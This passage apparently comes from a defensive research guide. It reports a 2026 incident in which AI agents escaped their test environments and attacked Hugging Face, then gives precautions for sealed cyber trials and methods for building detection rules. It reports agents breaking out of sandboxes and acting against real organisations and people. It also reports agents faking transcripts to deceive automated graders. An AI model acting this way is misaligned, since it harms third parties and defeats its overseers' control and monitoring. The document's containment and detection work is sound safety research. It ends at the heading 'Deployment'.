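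The events of May also suggest that the hacking benchmark was not the only cause. The agents that first tried to break into the package store were working on a spreadsheet, and the one that left the first note was looking for a file about proteins. Neither task involved hacking, but both were impossible with the tools provided, so these cases still fit the idea that blocked tasks lead to the behavior.

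Both explanations are probably right. The faults in the environment explain how the agents got out, and the broken tasks explain much of why they looked for a way out. But many people given an impossible test would report the problem, and the agents' training helps explain why they attacked a server instead. Repairing the test would have prevented this attack, but the agents would still have tended to respond this way to impossible tasks. Researchers could measure that tendency by giving the same agents solvable and unsolvable versions of a task on an isolated network.

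OpenAI kept the exact number of agents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how likely each model was to join the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied only about 5% of the attackers, but that could be because few of its agents were running.

### What the affected companies recorded

For people who write detection rules, the attack was an unplanned trial against a real company's defenses. Unlike most trials, it involved ordinary users, defenders who did not expect an attack, and a target that nobody had designed for testing.

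Hugging Face found the intrusion with AI-assisted detection. A language model sorts the company's security telemetry, and the attack was revealed by a combination of signals rather than one decisive alert. This fits Irregular's advice to look at sequences of related actions. Hugging Face has not said how many false alarms the system raises, so other companies can't tell how much work it would create for them.

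The company recognized that an autonomous system was attacking but could not identify the model. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, the attackers were an unreleased research model and a commercial model that its developer was running with reduced safeguards. A fingerprinting method that compares an attacker with known models would have had no template for the unreleased model.

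After the intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers, which may be far more than defenders could have seen at the time. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 of these actions, about 21%, on July 9, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The timeline labels that day's activity as the escape from the test environment and the setting up of remote control, so at least some of the reconstruction probably came from evidence outside the company's own network.

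HiddenLayer, an outside security company, also found traces of the agents. According to its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, its monitoring detected two public repositories where the agents had stored files. The company listed 547 items and retrieved 510. They included dozens of separately named tool families and four programs for controlling hijacked machines.

Such variety in a single attack supports the forecast by Mittelsteadt and colleagues that agents' tools will change too fast for file signatures to keep up. The agents' behavior seems to have been more familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says the attackers' speed and autonomy were new, not their moves. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to detection rules it already offers. This agrees with the practice-network trials,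 where techniques varied less than tools. But Elastic's comparison shows only that relevant rules exist. Testing whether they would have fired in time would require running them on Hugging Face's telemetry.

The clearest trace in OpenAI's own systems was the volume of entries. The part of the package store that housed the main message board eventually contained about 20 million files and folders. Some 1.2 million of these had names starting with the same two letters, which the agents used to mark their messages. After a first look at the rest, METR's impression was that under 5% resembled ordinary use. A rule that counted new entries per hour would very likely have detected this activity, even if its writer knew nothing about AI agents. Searching for the two letters would identify these particular agents precisely but would work poorly for detecting any others.

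Agents also left traces of how they organized themselves. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys and began signing messages to prove who had sent them. An investigator could use an attacker's shared files to learn how many agents were working together and which ones were giving orders, although a human group might coordinate in the same way.

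#### Matching the two sides

OpenAI and Hugging Face between them have the two logs that researchers normally get only from a planned trial, but neither company has published a comparison of the logs.

The transcripts that METR received would be difficult to turn into detection data because they gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate the action times, and they checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

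The agents also made some transcripts show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements seem to conflict, unless OpenAI means that agents fed the log false information but never changed what was stored. Either way, a trial should record an agent's commands at a point the agent can't reach, because the harness's record may be wrong.

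The agents' attempts at concealment were also unusual because they were aimed mostly at deceiving an automated scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. A criminal's agents would have no scorer to deceive and more reason to avoid detection by Hugging Face's staff, so they might leave fewer traces.

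When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. METR's investigators had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters. A company that plans to use AI to study an intrusion should test its chosen model on attack logs beforehand.

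### Legal and regulatory consequences

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI shut down the research model and related models, and on July 25 stopped all training of the research model. It has also promised tighter isolation and a faster process for stopping evaluations.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings of June 27 and July 5 seem likely to matter in the case, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI could argue that this was the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization. That would better explain why nobody foresaw the attack in May than why the evaluations resumed in July.

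Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Act might not apply to trials in which developers switch safeguards off.

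Penalties could make developers more careful but also less willing to share what they find. METR admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about the report, though it stands by its conclusions. A company facing a lawsuit has a similar reason to keep its logs private, and comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's requires both companies to release them.

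## Precautions before and during a trial

Most of the failures behind the July escapes were ordinary, such as a password that many agents shared and an alert that didn't stop the run. A small research team can avoid them, and has good reason to. AISI found that agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs in its July evaluation, or about 8%. If every run carried that risk independently, a trial of 20 runs would have an 82% chance of at least one such case. A team can't know its own rate in advance, but the risk should be much lower on a sealed network, because AISI's agents had open internet access and most of the trouble came from one agent's sustained effort.

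### Permission, scope and contacts

Before building anything, the team needs written permission from the owner of every machine and network in the trial. At a university, that usually includes the IT department. If a company hosts the model, that company should agree too, because its terms may forbid attacks. Permission keeps the researchers from breaking computer-misuse laws. It also keeps the university's security staff from shutting down the trial as a real intrusion or, worse, ignoring a real intrusion because they think it is the trial.

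The permission should list the machines the agent may attack, the actions it may not take, and the dates of the trial. AISI did not tell its agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. One agent then invented several people to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected the code.

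A written limit is still a weak barrier, since many of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while acknowledging that this was outside their task. In *Securing AI testing environments* (November 12, 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The team should therefore write the scope into both the agent's instructions and the firewall's rules.

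A risk assessment should work out how the agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection it has. This is also the first action on ASD's list. Each new model needs a new assessment, even if nothing else in the trial has changed, since the existing setup may have been safe only because earlier agents were weaker. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

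The assessment should also cover whether the agent can do the task. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when tools or internet access they expected were missing, and a sealed range can easily create that situation by accident. Before the first run, somebody should complete the task by the intended route, using only what the range contains. The instructions could also let the agent stop and report that it is stuck, which is easy to add and gives it an alternative to looking for a way out.

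Finally, the team needs a list of people to call if the agent reaches something it shouldn't. The list should include the university's security office, its internet provider, the model's provider, and the makers of the software on the range. The list prevents delays like the one in which OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same attack separately for days. After its own incident, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and to warn the users it had contacted.

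### Separate hardware and virtual machines

Many teams run agents in containers because containers are quick to create and delete. But containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape its container, as The Stack explains. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so it is a stronger barrier.

A virtual machine is no longer a strong enough barrier to use alone. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports a test at the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped a virtual machine three times. Dinaburg had told the agent to escape and had started it outside the virtual machine, so it may have had information that a contained agent would lack.

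OpenAI later used its own agents to test its defenses. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026), agents escaped from lightweight virtual machines in several experiments and found flaws in almost every remaining service that offered a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI had told them to look for weaknesses and had given some of them source code and technical documents, so these results don't show how often an agent would escape while doing another task.

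There seems to be no published controlled test in which hardened isolation held against agents this capable. The nearest evidence is partial:

- In Dinaburg's test, an additional layer of protection stopped one of the agent's other attempts.
- On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents had taken control of the virtual machine around its container when the network controls refused it access to the internet. It then got out through the package store.
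- Agents hijacked a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, which told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". But this was not a controlled test, and the agents may never have tried to attack the platform, since the application already gave them what they wanted.

A team should therefore use virtual machines but assume that the agent may leave them. The virtual machines should run on separate physical computers that hold no personal files, other research or access keys, and that have no wired or wireless link to the university's network. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) think full separation may be necessary for the most capable models. A university can arguably do this more easily than a company running tens of thousands of agents, because it needs only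 a few computers and a network switch.

Several barriers are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of three barriers. Its chance of getting past all three is 0.1% if the barriers are independent, but still 10% if one stolen password opens them all. OpenAI now limits high-risk agents' connections both at the virtual machine and at the surrounding group of computers, so that a fault in one set of controls doesn't disable the other.

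Better barriers also don't remove the agent's reasons for getting past them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. This is another reason to check that the task is solvable.

### Passwords and resets

Every password and key on the range should be new, work only there, and expire when the run ends. Many trials require the agent to collect passwords, and it may otherwise collect one that opens a real account. Each run also needs its own set. OpenAI's agents built their first message board without exploiting a software flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the package store.

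Between runs, the team should rebuild every machine from a clean copy instead of deleting whatever the last agent seems to have left. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. A cleanup like that could easily miss an account that a later agent would find.

A rebuild can also restore an old weakness, so the clean copy needs regular updates. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the package store after the July 5 alert without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The team can test the reset by leaving a marker file and an extra account on the range before it, then checking that both are gone after it.

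### What isolation costs in realism

A range sealed off from the internet is less realistic, because human attackers read about new flaws online, download tools and send stolen files to servers they control. An agent without internet access can do none of this. AISI allowed access so that its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do, which is a serious reason to allow it in a test of maximum ability.

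The case for giving the agent internet access is weaker in a trial that collects detection data, because most of the traces appear on the target's own machines and network. An imitation payroll company's logs would record the scan, the unfamiliar login and the new archive file even if the agent had no internet access. The traces most likely to be lost without it involve an outside address, such as a tool download or a large upload. Simulated services can supply most of these. If the range includes a server that imitates an outside file store, the company's firewall will still record a large transfer to an address that has not appeared in its logs before.

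The simulated services need care because one that is useful to the agent can also give it a way out of the test environment, as OpenAI's package store did. A safer package store is read-only, with a separate copy for each agent, and the team fills it by hand before the trial. If an agent needs a missing package, the team can add it between runs.

Developers and evaluators have both moved toward tighter isolation since July. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs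 tests. AISI hasn't ruled out internet access, but teams must now justify it each time.

Researchers could measure what isolation removes from the data without giving an attack agent internet access. Human testers could attack the same range twice, once sealed and once with ordinary internet access. If their traces barely differed, the sealed range would probably be good enough for agents too. If the traces differed a lot, the team could use the differences to decide which outside services to simulate better.

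### The connection to a hosted model

An agent that uses a hosted model can't work on a fully sealed network, because it has to exchange messages with the provider for each decision. This connection deserves more attention than any other part of the setup. Green points out that the package store was the only way out that OpenAI had permitted, and that the agents used it to get out. In September, another OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot through a mistake in the company's network filters, according to DIGIT.

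The simplest solution is to avoid the connection by running an open-weight model on the team's own hardware. This requires a computer with enough memory, and the model will be about half a year behind the best hosted models in cyber ability, but that seems a good trade-off for a university trial. To collect realistic traces of malware that consults a model, the team can still set up an imitation provider on the range that forwards requests to the local model.

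A team that needs a hosted model should place a relay between the range and the provider. The relay is a small program on a separate computer that forwards requests to one address and refuses everything else. It should record every message and add the account key itself, so that the agent never holds the key. The harness must run the agent's commands only inside the range and never on the computer that has the outside connection.

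The team also has to switch off any web search, code execution or file storage that the provider offers. If the model can search the web from the provider's computers, the agent has internet access that the team's firewall can't block or detect. The provider also receives everything in the agent's messages, which may include a working attack on an unreported flaw. The team should agree with the provider beforehand on how long it keeps those messages and who can read them.

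A relay reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the relay is software and may have flaws of its own. It should therefore do as little as possible.

### Logs that the agent can't change

During a run, the logs should go immediately to a computer that accepts new records from the range and refuses everything else, including logins and deletions. METR found that OpenAI's agents looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and an attacker that takes over the defender's tools could edit or delete the target's logs. A team that keeps its only records on the target may lose the data and, if something goes wrong, the evidence of what happened.

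The agent's side needs the same protection. The harness can send its record of each command to the log computer before running the command, and the entrance to the range can record the command again as it arrives. A mismatch between the two records would reveal tampering or a fault in the harness.

### People who can stop the run

Somebody has to watch each run and have permission to end it without asking anyone. Attack trials are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker and will set off alarms repeatedly. The boundary is much easier to monitor, because no machine on a sealed range has any reason to contact an outside address. A single attempt to do so is enough to stop the run.

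AISI discovered its incident when a boundary alert flagged data leaving one of its systems through the anonymity network Tor. Staff ended every run within an hour, but the agents had begun acting against real people and organizations up to three days before the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI thinks monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught the agents sooner.

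A quick alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's August plan set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the unauthorized connection within 15 minutes, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the connection began, according to DIGIT. Under the August plan, staff should have paused the run within 75 minutes of the start of the connection.

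In a small trial, the team can follow a stricter rule and stop the run at any alarm before investigating. If the alarm is false, the team loses one run. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures in advance, and the team can test them with a harmless script that tries to contact an outside address.

Some teams may want a second AI model to read the agent's reasoning for signs of trouble. This could provide earlier warnings, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

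### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials give the team another chance to notice if an agent leaves the range without setting off a network alarm. These are fake keys and passwords that give no access but trigger an alert when somebody tries them. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its own systems.

Where the team puts a decoy determines what an alert means. If a fake password exists only on the computer that hosts the virtual machines, an agent that uses it has left its virtual machine. If a fake key appears to be for an outside website that the team controls, an attempt to use it there means the agent, or something carrying its data, has reached the internet. Using a decoy should trigger the alert, rather than reading it, since an agent collecting passwords will read whatever it finds.

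An untriggered decoy proves very little, because the agent may have recognized it or ignored it. Decoys can also contaminate the data. If the agent spends ten minutes trying a fake key, the team needs to label that activity so nobody later mistakes it for a typical trace of an attack.

### Limits on time, spending and numbers

The longer OpenAI let its agents work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. A time limit therefore reduces the risk, and it may not lose much data. In the trial by Balassone and colleagues, every enterprise run was effectively decided within two or three hours, well before the session ended.

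A spending limit prevents a stuck agent from using up the budget overnight and caps how much reasoning the agent can put into finding a way out of the test environment. With a hosted model, the limit should be set on the account with the provider, where the agent can't change it.

A small team should run one agent at a time unless it wants to study cooperation, because agents can help one another. According to METR, OpenAI's agents achieved things as a group that none could have managed alone. Early runs should be short and closely supervised. General guidance on AI agents from ASD (2026) recommends increasing their autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature.

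### Handling the results

When a run ends, the team should copy the evidence before resetting the range. Files OpenAI had preserved helped it connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Copies of the logs are dangerous because a complete log of a successful attack may contain everything another attacker needs to repeat it. The team should encrypt them, store them on a computer without a network connection, limit access to named people, and set a date for deleting anything it no longer needs. In publications, the team can usually describe the traces an attack left without including the commands that produced them.

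An agent may also discover an unknown flaw. The team should report it privately to the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing any log that reveals it, because real attackers could otherwise exploit it. OpenAI reported a flaw in the package store to its developer on July 6, the day after finding that agents had taken over the store. After its later tests, OpenAI also worked with the maintainers of several open-source isolation tools to fix the flaws its agents had found, as DIGIT reports.

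The team should write an incident report for any action outside the scope, even if it failed or did no harm. They should then review every run, because the first alert may not reveal the full extent of the problem. AISI's alert led staff to one run, and their review of all 122 found unsanctioned actions in ten. Reading that many transcripts is slow, but AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

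### A checklist for a small university trial

Suppose a lecturer and two students want to record traces from the payroll task. They plan 20 runs of an attack agent and 20 of a benign agent that backs up the same folder. Each run lasts at most three hours, so they could do two a day and finish in 20 working days. They use an open-weight model on their own hardware.

| Precaution | What the team arranges | Ready when |
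|---|---|---|
| Permission | A letter from the department and the IT office that names the machines and dates | Security staff know whom to call about the trial |
| Scope | The agent may attack only the 14 machines of the imitation company | The instructions and the firewall contain the same list |
| Risk assessment | A page on how this model could misuse each tool and connection | Somebody outside the team has looked for gaps |
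| Contacts | Security office, internet provider and software makers | A student has checked every number and address |
| Hardware | Three wiped computers, for the model and harness, the range, and the logs, on a switch with no other cable and no wireless | None of the three can reach an outside address |
| Supplies | Read-only tools, a simulated mail server and a simulated outside file store | A student completes the task using only these |
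| Passwords | A script creates a new set for each run | The set from the last run no longer works |
| Reset | The team rebuilds the range from an updated copy | A marker file and an extra account disappear |
| Logs | Records go straight to the log computer | The range can add records but can't log in or delete any |
| Monitoring | One person attends every run and may unplug the range | A rehearsed stop takes less than a minute |
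| Decoys | A fake password on the host and a fake key to a website the team controls | Trying each one raises an alert |
| Limits | One agent, three hours and a fixed number of tokens | A test run stops at each limit without help |
| Storage | An encrypted drive in a locked cabinet, with a deletion date | Two named people can open it |
| Disclosure | One person reports new flaws to the software's maker | The team has agreed not to publish before a fix |
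| Incidents | Any attempt to leave the range stops the trial until a written review | The IT office has agreed to receive the report |

If the team switches to a hosted model, it needs a fourth computer for the relay, the provider's written consent and a spending cap on the account. The hardware test should then show that the relay can reach only the provider's address and that the other three computers still can't reach anything outside the range.

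## Turning traces into detection rules

Suppose the small university trial is over, and in 18 of its 20 attack runs the agent reads a configuration file on the web server, finds the backup account's password in it, and signs in to the file server with that account within two minutes. The team wants to turn this sequence into a detection rule that other companies could use. Writing the rule might take an afternoon, but finding out whether it would work on another network without giving the staff too many false alarms takes much longer.

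### Labeling the trace

The team starts by matching the target's log with the harness's record and labeling each event. Part of one run might look like this:

| Time | Event in the target's log | Harness's record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | A command shell on the web server reads a configuration file | Search for stored passwords | Attack, Unsecured Credentials |
| 14:04:31 | The backup account signs in to the file server from the web server | Remote login | Attack, Valid Accounts |
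| 14:05:00 | The backup account signs in to the file server from its usual machine | Nothing | Scheduled backup |

Without the harness's record, the team could easily mistake the scheduled backup for part of the attack. Each label should also name the run, the model and the harness, because the team will later need to set aside whole models and harnesses for testing.

Software can do much of the work of turning traces into detection rules. In *Ares*, an open-source system from the security company Dreadnode, seven specialized AI agents attack a Windows network while a second group of agents investigates and can write detection rules. Nobody can list the expected events in advance because the attackers choose their own route. When the attack ends, the system converts its record of the attack into an answer key for scoring the investigators. Ordinary programs, not a model, extract the attackers'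 discoveries from the output of their tools, so an agent's false claim to control the network adds nothing to the key.

Dreadnode has mainly used this data to improve the investigating agents, which read their scores and then rewrote their own instructions and tools. According to results it presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, six rounds of this raised their overall score from 55% to 75% on the attacks they had practiced on, and from 54% to 72% on a separate set that looked substantially different. These figures measure how well an agent reconstructs an attack, but the same answer key could also be used to score how well a rule detects one.

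In one demonstration, Dreadnode's detections covered 91% of the attackers' 175 actions. The actions they missed are more useful to the university team. The attackers got three of their four passwords by reading them from places where somebody had left them. The investigators saw activity for two of the three, but classified it as ordinary file access and the start of a service. The first half of the university's trace is the same kind of event, so it will probably make a weak rule by itself.

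### Removing what belongs to the range

A rule copied straight from the log would work only on the university's range, so the team has to decide where each part of the trace came from.

| Part of the trace | Likely source | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The web server's address and the file's name | The range | Leave them out |
| A password in a configuration file | The range's designers, who planted it | Keep it only if agents also search such files on other ranges |
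| The backup account | The company's setup | Let each company fill in its own accounts |
| A sign-in from an unfamiliar machine | The task | Keep it |
| The 81 seconds between reading and signing in | The model, the harness and the hardware | Allow ten minutes |

These are guesses until the team changes the range and runs the attack again. The team could rename every machine and account, or move the password from the configuration file to an old script. If the agent still uses the backup account from the web server, the rule should include the sign-in but not the configuration file. Dreadnode's lab has a generator that replaces the names, accounts and passwords throughout the network. Its original purpose was to prevent a model from reusing a route from a public walkthrough in its training data. Dreadnode estimates that the lab can produce about 240,000 different attack paths. All of them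 come from one basic network design, so a rule that works on every path could still fail at a company with a different design.

CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) objects more broadly that testing based on synthetic scenarios has limited value if it doesn't reflect the traces and habits seen in real intrusions. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in this view because it sells security products built on its customers' telemetry, but the point is fair. However, victims have yet to publish much telemetry, so trial data is often the only data available.

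### How general the rule should be

The easiest rule to write would look for the agent's scanning tool and ignore the passwords. Many programs send websites a short identifying label called a user agent string, and attack tools often have a distinctive default. The rule *Hack Tool User Agent* (Roth, 2017) looks for such labels, and *Suspicious User-Agents Related To Recon Tools* (Bencherchali and Shelton, 2022) looks for the defaults of scanning tools. More recently, Elastic's *Entra ID Kali365 Default User-Agent Detected* (2026) looks for the label of Kali365, a criminal phishing service whose desktop program sends its own name and version number when it uses stolen logins.

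Rules that match a tool's default label, such as Kali365, are accurate because developers of legitimate software have no reason to use that name, but they go out of date quickly. Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, which ranks traces by how hard they are for attackers to change, puts such labels only halfway up. An attacker can often change the label with one setting, and an agent could do so in seconds if its operator asked. Even if nobody tries to evade it, a rule that matches the whole label could fail when the tool's next version comes out. Such rules are still worth having, since they take little effort to write and many attackers never change the default. But trials probably make them look better than they are, because agents that lose nothing by being noticed have no reason to change the default either.

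At the other extreme, the team could look for something every thief has to do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues discuss "invariant behaviors", actions that an attacker can't avoid without giving up the objective. Anyone who steals the payroll folder has to open it, so a thief couldn't evade a rule that raised an alert each time someone did. But everyone in the payroll department opens it too, so the rule would raise too many false alerts to be useful.

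Flagging the backup account's sign-in from an unfamiliar machine is a reasonable compromise, because the sign-in is fairly hard for an attacker to avoid and rare in legitimate work. The team could add a stricter rule that also requires a program on the same machine to have read a password file in the previous ten minutes. This rule would miss more attacks, but its alerts would give analysts a better reason to respond immediately.

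### Writing the rule

Most large companies collect their logs in a central system, and each system has its own language for rules. Sigma is a common text format that software can translate into those languages. According to *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), a paper on a language model for writing detection rules, the supported systems include Splunk, Elastic and Microsoft Sentinel. A simple Sigma version of the team's rule could look like this:

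```yaml
title: Backup account signs in from an unfamiliar machine
status: experimental
tags:
  - attack.t1078
logsource:
  product: windows
  service: security
detection:
  selection:
    EventID: 4624
    TargetUserName: 'svc-backup'
  known_machines:
    IpAddress:
      - '10.0.0.20'
      - '10.0.0.21'
  condition: selection and not known_machines
level: medium
```

The tag is ATT&CK's number for Valid Accounts. The `logsource` part selects the Windows security log, where event 4624 is a successful sign-in. The rule raises an alert when the backup account signs in from any address except the two listed. Each company would replace the account name and addresses with its own.

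The fixed list simplifies the original rule, which looked back over ninety days and therefore requires stored data about earlier events. *RulePilot* (2025) criticizes Sigma because most Sigma rules match a pattern in a single event, while rules written for one product can track activity over time. Sigma's newer correlation rules can count or link events, but not every log system supports them. The team might publish the simple version in Sigma and describe the ninety-day version in words.

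A correctly formatted rule can still be worthless. *Sigma-Hunter* lists several causes, including the wrong log, missing exceptions, and telemetry that the company doesn't collect. Many of these failures give no sign that anything is wrong. If the file server doesn't record successful sign-ins, the team's rule will never fire, and the company may conclude that nobody has misused the account. Professional rules have the same problem. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is meant to detect AI tools reading stored passwords and keys, but it notes that on Linux the rule can detect only the creation of such files, not access to them.

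AI models can help write detection rules, but the rules need testing even when the research behind them is good. In one worked example from *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for this task, an agent had to detect the misuse of a command that schedules tasks. The agent earned nearly full marks for finding the right reports, ATT&CK technique and logs, but its finished rule had an F1 score of only 0.35.

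*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes a system that adapts existing Sigma rules to attacks described in written reports, with two language models refining each draft rule. A labeled trial log could give such a system a recording of the attack to test the draft rule on, which a written report usually lacks.

### Testing on unfamiliar agents

So far the team knows that its trace appears in 18 of 20 runs of one model in one harness. It needs runs with other models and harnesses. The team should set aside every run of one model, write the rule from the rest, and look at the runs it set aside only after the rule is written, to test it. Setting aside runs at random isn't enough, because runs of the same model resemble one another. The team should then do the same for each harness.

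An evaluation of a detection rule should report results separately for each model. Suppose the rule fires in all ten runs of each of three models, but in only one of ten runs of a fourth. The overall detection rate is 31 of 40, or 78%, but an attacker who uses the fourth model would nearly always evade the rule.

The team can test each new version of the rule on the stored logs instead of repeating the attacks. Dreadnode does something similar with its investigating agents, replaying recorded logs to them at the original speed so that a better score can't come from an easier attack. However, a recorded attacker can't respond to being blocked, so the team still needs to test the finished rule in a few live runs to see whether the agent gives up on the backup account or finds another way to use it.

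### False alarms when attacks are rare

Harmless activity is a harder test for a detection rule than attacks are, because there is so much more of it. Suppose a company has a million sessions, of which 10 are hostile. A rule that catches 90% of the hostile sessions and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others would flag 9 hostile sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Hostile sessions | Harmless sessions |
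|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | About 1,000 |
| No alert | 1 | About 999,000 |

Even with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, the staff will spend about 84 hours finding nine attacks.

In general, if a share *p* of sessions is hostile, and the rule catches a share *r* of those and falsely flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

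*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Half the alerts will be real if there are as many true alarms as false ones. Here, that means nine false alarms among nearly a million harmless sessions, a false-alarm rate of about 9 in a million.

A small trial can't show that a rule is this good. To put a 95% upper bound of 9 in a million on the false-alarm rate, the team would need about 333,000 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms, and it has only 20 benign runs. Those runs can expose a bad rule with little effort, since even one false alarm among them would be a serious warning, but only a real company's telemetry can show that a rule is good enough. The security company Mitiga tests its candidate rules in roughly this order. Reviewers first list the harmless activity that might set off a rule, and the rules that survive then run on real customer data.

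Requiring two signs at once reduces false alarms most when the signs rarely occur together in harmless sessions. Suppose an unfamiliar sign-in and the reading of a password file each occur in 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless sessions. Either sign alone would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million harmless sessions. If the signs are independent, a rule that requires both will catch about 81% of attacks and raise about one false alarm per million. But if half the harmless sessions with one sign also have the other, the rule will raise about 500. Such overlap can easily occur, because a harmless agent repairing a broken backup may read the configuration file that holds the password and then sign in.

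### Benign agents that set off attack rules

Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) examines a week of June telemetry from Windows machines on which AI coding agents had set off rules written to catch attackers. Some of Sophos's rules block an action, while others silently record it.

| Purpose the rule associates with the activity | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
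|---|---|---|
| Getting passwords and other credentials | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Running suspicious commands | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Avoiding detection | Under 5% | 38.5% |
| Communicating with an attacker's server | Under 5% | 34.0% |

The agents mostly seem to have been doing legitimate work using methods that attackers also use. One add-on, which lets Claude Code operate a web browser, decrypted the browser's stored login data, much as password-stealing malware does. OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website. When a rule blocked its first method, it tried variations and then switched to another Windows utility, which a different rule blocked. Sophos points out that such switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. It is now poor evidence of an attack, though it may still be a good sign of an agent.

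These percentages show how the hits divide between types of rule, not how often a benign agent triggers a rule. Calculating that would also require the number of machines where agents ran without any hits. Sophos also judged most of the activity harmless from context. It couldn't tell whether one attempt by Cursor, another coding tool, to place a script in the Windows Startup folder was harmless, because Sophos did not have the script's contents.

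In June 2026, researchers reported a separate experiment that measured false alarms directly, using AI agents' own logs. They tested a detector for attacks that plant harmful instructions in an agent's memory, so that the agent later sends private data to an outsider. The detector flagged any memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. When the agent could reach its memory only through a logged tool, all 289 successful attacks contained this sequence. But agents also look things up before sending messages in normal use, and the detector flagged 25% to 58% of harmless cases in a test with 13 models. If 1% of cases were attacks, fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct. The researchers withdrew their earlier advice to use the sequence as a first filter.

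That detector used the agent's log rather than a target's telemetry, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well the backup-account rule would work. But the rule could fail for the same reason. A step that every attack requires can also be required for honest work, and attack data alone can't show whether it is.

When a benign agent sets off a rule, one sensible response is to add the narrowest possible exception. Elastic's rule on sensitive files exempts Claude on Windows when it reads one particular file in its own folder. Exempting everything Claude does would be simpler, but it would hide malware that works through installed AI tools, as QUIETVAULT does. The other sensible response is to leave the rule alone. Sophos adjusted an old rule about the formatting of PowerShell commands, but it thinks some rules should keep firing because the activity is risky whoever does it. That seems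 right for browser passwords, because a company that wants its agents to decrypt them should have to explicitly choose to allow it.

Another Elastic rule goes further, giving some alerts a risk score of 99 and the highest severity. It applies when Elastic's EDR product raises an alert about an AI coding tool or a program that the tool started, because someone may have hijacked the tool (Elastic, 2026). On Sophos's evidence, many of these alerts could come from coding agents solving ordinary problems. Both companies have a reasonable case, and the better policy depends on how often attackers hijack such tools, which neither has measured publicly.

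### Deployment

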